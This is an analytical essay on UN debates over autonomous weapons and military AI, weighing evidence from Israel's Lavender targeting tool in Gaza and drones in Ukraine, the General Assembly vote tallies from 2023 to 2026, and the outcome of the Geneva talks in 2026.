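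Israel's submission for the Secretary-General's 2024 report, A/79/88, does not mention Gaza either. This is not very surprising, since he had asked about autonomous weapons and Israel does not consider Lavender a weapon, or even a system. The submission is still relevant because in it Israel argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient for any future use of autonomous weapons and that international law contained no requirement of "human control". Israel added that human control might help an army meet its obligations in some circumstances, but was not an end in itself.

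In its answer to the press, by contrast, the military stressed that human analysts verify every target. The two positions are compatible, because an army may require something of its own officers without wanting a treaty to require it of every state. But if Israel's legal view is correct, a cursory check is unlawful only when it leads the army to break another rule, such as the duty to take precautions.

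### Whether software that only recommends belongs in the debate

Lavender and the Gospel are decision-support systems and cannot attack anything. Even on the officers' account, one person approved the name, another marked the house and an aircrew dropped the bomb. In the week of the Lavender article, Fortune (2024) pointed out that most warnings about AI in war had concerned "Terminator-style autonomous weapons", which were a different danger. Human Rights Watch agrees that the tools are not autonomous weapons, because a person separately decides on each attack and carries it out. Its view carries some weight because it has long sought a treaty and would have benefited from saying the opposite. A treaty limited to weapons that both select and attack targets would not have applied to these strikes.

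The usual answer is that a person who approves whatever the software proposes is not really deciding. Several states rejected "nominal human input" in 2024 for this reason. Human Rights Watch adds that the tools share problems with autonomous weapons, since nobody can properly check how they reach their results and people tend to trust a machine that seems accurate and unbiased. It cites studies in which people kept relying on automated outputs despite contradictory information.

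If the officers told the truth, this answer is right about the selection of junior targets. Checking that a target was male could remove a woman from the list, but not a policeman, a relative of a fighter or a man with the same name as one. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If instead the military is right that analysts examined each person independently, Lavender is an ordinary intelligence tool and the comparison with autonomous weapons largely fails.

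The answer works less well for the rest of the process. People decided to treat members of Hamas's armed wing as targets regardless of rank, to attack them at home, to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each, and to lower the threshold when targets ran short. An army that made the same decisions with a handmade list would also have killed many families, though more slowly. The speed is important. In earlier wars an officer had to assemble evidence against each person, which was feasible for a few dozen senior commanders but not for tens of thousands of junior fighters. Lavender's main contribution was probably to make a very permissive policy workable on that scale.

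More human judgement would not necessarily have saved lives, either. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly". He may be right about the soldier, but the software could only be as restrained as the people who set its threshold, and they set it in the same weeks, amid the same losses.

Extending a treaty on autonomous weapons to cover cursory approval would also be difficult. An inspector can check whether a drone has a control link, but can hardly establish afterwards how carefully an analyst considered a name. Existing law covers much of the problem, because it requires precautions and presumes that a person is a civilian. In Human Rights Watch's view, Israeli forces would violate the laws of war if they acted on the tools' recommendations without sufficient scrutiny and harmed civilians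 as a result.

Gaza is more useful for deciding what a treaty should mean by human control. According to the officers, the human check stopped being meaningful within weeks, under pressure for more targets and after a sample had suggested that the software was usually right. A treaty that only required a person to approve every attack would allow this. For the rule to have any effect, negotiators would have to specify what the person must know and verify, and how much time that takes. This is a good reason to cite Gaza in a debate about autonomous weapons, even though Lavender is not one.

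### The separate resolutions on military AI

Since 2024 the General Assembly has also been able to discuss decision-support systems directly, under a separate series of resolutions on artificial intelligence in the military domain. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsor the series, which covers far more than weapons. The first resolution, 79/239, led to a report by the Secretary-General in 2025, A/80/78. The second, 80/58, convened three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

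The First Committee approved the second text on 6 November 2025, the same day as that year's resolution on autonomous weapons. The chair announced 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 5 abstentions, according to the automatic transcript by UN Transcripts. The United States, Israel and Russia voted against. The American delegate said that the United States would reject any UN effort to assert control over AI, and that the resolution risked leading to a global regime that would constrain American forces. Russia had also opposed the first resolution. Its delegate objected to the concept of "responsible" use, which he called a Western idea unknown to humanitarian law, and said the text exaggerated the risks. A week and a half earlier, Russia had told the committee that weapons with AI were already more accurate than human operators and had reduced violations of the law.

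Other objections came from states that wanted stronger language on human control. Mexico voted in favour but was concerned about resistance to clear references to human control. Egypt, another supporter, said that nobody should disregard human control or water down references to it where human lives were at stake. The resolutions on military AI therefore apply much more naturally to systems like Lavender than the resolutions on autonomous weapons do, but they offer less of what Lavender's critics want.

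The sponsors are deliberately proceeding step by step and have not committed to any particular outcome, such as a treaty. The Geneva exchanges were open to all states, the ICRC, researchers, companies and civil society. Participants were to share views on the Secretary-General's report, proposals for new norms and next steps, but had no mandate to negotiate rules. Under the resolution, the UN's disarmament office was to send the First Committee a factual summary afterwards.

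## The case for urgency, the replies and the votes

People who cite both wars usually argue that states should negotiate a treaty now because autonomous weapons are already in use, they harm civilians or weaken human control, and they are spreading faster than diplomats can agree on rules.

### The argument from both wars

Stop Killer Robots made the clearest recent case for urgency in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, a briefing from August 2026. The campaign wrote that armies were now deploying autonomous weapons, "for example in Ukraine", and that reports had linked military AI "more broadly" to serious harm to civilians in Israel's operations in Gaza and American operations in Iran. It concluded that starting negotiations had never been more feasible or more urgent. The briefing was more careful than the campaign's 2024 statement because it distinguished autonomous weapons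 from other military AI.

One weakness in the argument is that the two wars support different premises. Ukraine supports the premise that the weapons are in use, while Gaza mainly supports the one about human control. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is the only detailed public case that fits both, and it dates from July 2026, years after the argument was first made. A speaker can still connect the two wars by arguing that officers who stop checking a list of names under pressure would supervise an autonomous weapon no better. This inference is reasonable, but the evidence from Gaza does not demonstrate it.

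In their renewed appeal of August 2026, Guterres and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", The Irish Times reported. They may have meant the autonomous targeting of human beings, since Blanchard quotes Guterres calling that "a moral line that must not be crossed". A drone that looks for lorries or fuel tanks may kill people without crossing that line, so the world could be close to it even if autonomous weapons are already in use.

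Many delegates in New York have spoken about current wars in more general terms. According to Acheson (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5*, most states in the First Committee's October 2025 debates on new military technology pleaded for an end to conflicts "currently being waged with weapons that already exist". Such a plea gives no particular reason to regulate autonomous weapons first.

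By 2026 the list of wars cited had grown. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, named Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa as places where autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", were spreading. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune named Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The longer list adds less evidence than it seems to, because Deen treats drones and autonomous weapons as nearly the same thing, the Reuters report identifies no system or strike, and Stop Killer Robots itself classes the Iranian case as military AI more broadly.

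The premise about speed has the best support. CSIS described full autonomy as absent from the battlefield in early 2025 and as probably present a year later, while states in Geneva were still discussing a definition. But speed alone does not show that states must act now, since governments banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 after decades of use. The argument also depends on the assumption that agreement gets harder once armies depend on a weapon. Ukraine is fairly good evidence for this, because many of its officials and companies now have a stake in autonomy.

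### Whether existing law is enough

Russia gave the fullest statement of this reply after the committee vote of November 2024. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and "does not need to be modernized or adapted". Russia opposed "artificial" prohibitions and deadlines and wanted states to implement existing rules in good faith. It also objected to the resolution's emphasis on ethics and human rights, which it did not consider sufficient grounds for restricting a weapon. Russia did not mention Ukraine. The United States and Israel also regard existing law as adequate.

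This reply is strong for attacks that are already unlawful whatever weapon is used, because a government that breaks existing rules may well break new ones.

It is weaker on what a person must do before and during an attack. Humanitarian law requires precautions but does not specify what an operator must know about an area before releasing a drone that will choose its own target there, or how long the drone may search. States also disagree about whether the law requires human control at all, so a written, agreed reading would be useful even if it created no new duty. States could put that reading in a treaty or agree on an interpretation instead.

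### Whether to keep the work in Geneva

On 12 May 2025, at the informal consultations in New York, an Australian diplomat read a joint statement for 21 states, including France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom (Australian Mission to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). The states said that "a process outside the GGE would take us backwards rather than forwards", referring to the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva. They argued that the group had the necessary military, technical and legal expertise, allowed states outside the CCW to attend as observers, and offered the best chance of a result every state could accept. They saw the New York meeting as an opportunity to tell other countries about the group's work and invite them to join the CCW.

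Russia made a similar argument in 2024, calling the New York consultations a "parallel discussion track" with no added value. But Russia also rejects new law, whereas the 21 praised the group's progress towards an instrument. Keeping the subject in Geneva preserves Russia's veto over rules it does not want. Most of the others probably prefer Geneva because they want to keep Russia, China and the United States in the talks.

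In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), Stop Killer Robots answered that the subject needed a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". Events in 2026 gave both sides evidence. The Geneva group agreed on a text in September, but Russia's opposition then weakened the decision on what to do with it. Russia could not have blocked a majority vote in New York, though the result would not have bound it.

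### Military value

Russia complained in 2024 that the resolution dwelt on "challenges" and "concerns". It said autonomous weapons could be much more effective than human operators and reduce errors, so any discussion had to cover their advantages too. Blanchard, who wants regulation, lists much the same advantages as Ukrainian officials and adds that the weapons are expendable if armies build them cheaply.

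The war in Ukraine makes all this more credible. But most of the demonstrated benefit there comes from terminal guidance, which a treaty on weapons that select their own targets could still allow. The reported success rates also don't measure whether drones that choose their own targets harm fewer civilians than drones flown by a pilot with a camera.

The usefulness of autonomous weapons helps explain why a treaty is difficult. The more the fighting in Ukraine persuades governments that autonomy works, the less willing they will be to give it up while an enemy keeps it. The evidence that makes rules seem more urgent therefore also makes the most important states less likely to accept them. Usefulness is still a poor reason to leave a weapon unregulated, and the two-tier approach that many states favour would allow some autonomous weapons under conditions.

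### Treaty or nothing

Blanchard agrees that the matter is urgent but disputes the conclusion. He thinks the debate is stuck in a "ban or bust" mentality, which assumes that states will either negotiate a binding treaty or achieve nothing. His research with a colleague found that policymakers were considering a wider range of results, including political declarations and guidance on how existing law applies. Some officials feared that a modest agreement would close off a stronger one later, while others saw it as a step towards one. Little of this reaches public debate, he writes, because speaking time is short and governments keep their deliberations confidential.

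Stop Killer Robots takes the opposite view of intermediate steps. It said in its August briefing that more discussion was not enough and that states should negotiate for one year to reach further agreement. It also wanted the negotiators to ban autonomous weapons that target people, which the Geneva text did not address.

Blanchard is right that states have other options, and the Assembly's own resolutions are one example. But the record of such steps gives the campaign some reason for impatience. In 2019 the CCW parties agreed on guiding principles that affirmed human responsibility for decisions about these weapons, and within about six years Russia had probably fielded a weapon that selects its own targets. The principles demanded so little that they did not forbid this, so Russia's drones do not prove that non-binding rules are useless.

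### The votes

| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | No result published by early December |

The committee results for 2023 come from Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), and the Assembly results for that year come from Human Rights Watch. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, lists the committee results for 2024 and 2025 in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) and the 2025 edition. The 2026 figure is from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

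+972 Magazine published its Lavender investigation in April 2024, between the first and second rounds of voting. The number of states in favour in the full Assembly then rose from 152 to 166, which Human Rights Watch (2024) called a record that showed the urgent need for a treaty. But 26 states did not take part in the 2023 vote, held on 22 December, compared with nine the following year. Among states that voted or abstained, support fell from 91.0 to 90.2 percent in the full Assembly and from 92.7 to 91.0 percent in the committee. The Lavender report may have changed how some governments spoke, but it had no visible effect on the share of states in favour.

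Like the 2025 text, the first two resolutions do not name Ukraine or Gaza. In 2024, the sponsors added the phrase about exacerbating existing conflicts. The 2023 text had listed only the risks of an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and proliferation.

The Assembly's wording on the treaty itself became softer. In 2024 it noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations. A year later, as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), it noted his calls to "commence" them. The campaign complained in 2024 that a few highly militarised states had cut back the text and that the Assembly had failed to respond to the urgency of current conflicts. This complaint is more credible because the campaign had an interest in reporting that its evidence was having an effect.

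### Whether the war in Ukraine changed votes

Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained in the vote on 2 December 2024, according to the United Nations' record. None of the six had abstained or voted against a year earlier. None explained its vote individually in the First Committee, although the United States delivered an explanation for a group of states.

The most likely reason is the New York consultations, which were new in the 2024 text. The committee approved the paragraph convening them by 131 votes to 4 with 20 abstentions, the most on any part of the resolution. All of the six except Ukraine later joined Australia's statement against moving the work out of Geneva. But the consultations cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the other states that joined the statement voted for the resolution.

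Fear of Russia probably accounts for some of the difference. All six governments see Russia as a direct military threat. Because of that threat, the Baltic states and Poland also moved in 2025 to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. But Finland has a longer border with Russia than any of the six except Ukraine, and it voted in favour. If the war influenced these votes, it made the governments closest to the fighting more cautious about the resolution, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument from urgency.

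Abstentions in the full Assembly fell from 15 to seven in 2025, when the sponsors no longer proposed a meeting in New York. Some of the six almost certainly voted in favour again, which fits the explanation about the forum.

The sponsors changed more than the voters did. Stop Killer Robots' lists of co-sponsors include 15 NATO members in 2023, three in 2024 and only Belgium in 2025. Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Germany, Italy and Luxembourg sponsored the first resolution but later signed the statement that Australia read. The State of Palestine appears on the lists from 2024 onwards. The Assembly gave it the right to sponsor resolutions on general subjects only that year, so the war in Gaza may not explain the change. Ukraine is on none of the three lists.

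India voted against the resolution in 2023 and abstained in 2024. In *India's Explanation of Vote* (2024), the Indian Mission to the United Nations said that the Geneva group was already dealing with the full range of concerns.

The most important change came in 2025, when the United States voted against the third resolution after supporting the first two. Israel, which had previously abstained, also voted against it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to President Trump's aim of winning a "race" in AI. The change in American policy extended well beyond weapons. That autumn the United States also demanded a vote on a resolution about environmental norms in disarmament, which the Assembly had adopted without a vote in 2024. The new administration's hostility to UN rules explains this change much better than events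 in Ukraine or Gaza do.

### What followed in Geneva

By September 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva group's text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces this support to a joint statement that Brazil read for 42 countries a year earlier. The group reached agreement on 5 September and left the next step to the convention's Review Conference in November.

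Guterres told that conference in a video message that "the nature of warfare is changing" and urged states to move towards negotiating a binding instrument. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel did not. Some formal meetings had to be cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and diplomats spent the last night arguing over a few words.

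The talks finished after four in the morning on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, but did not settle whether the instrument would be legally binding. The Secretary-General had set a deadline of 2026 for a finished treaty. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described a softened agreement to extend the discussions for two more years. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called it a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that it was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

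Supporters of a treaty could also use Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol. If a majority of at least 65 parties agree, a negotiating conference open to all states must follow. The 66 parties that have endorsed the text would be just enough. But calling a text a good basis for talks is easier than convening a conference that Russia and the United States oppose, and the proposal would fall short if two supporters dropped out.
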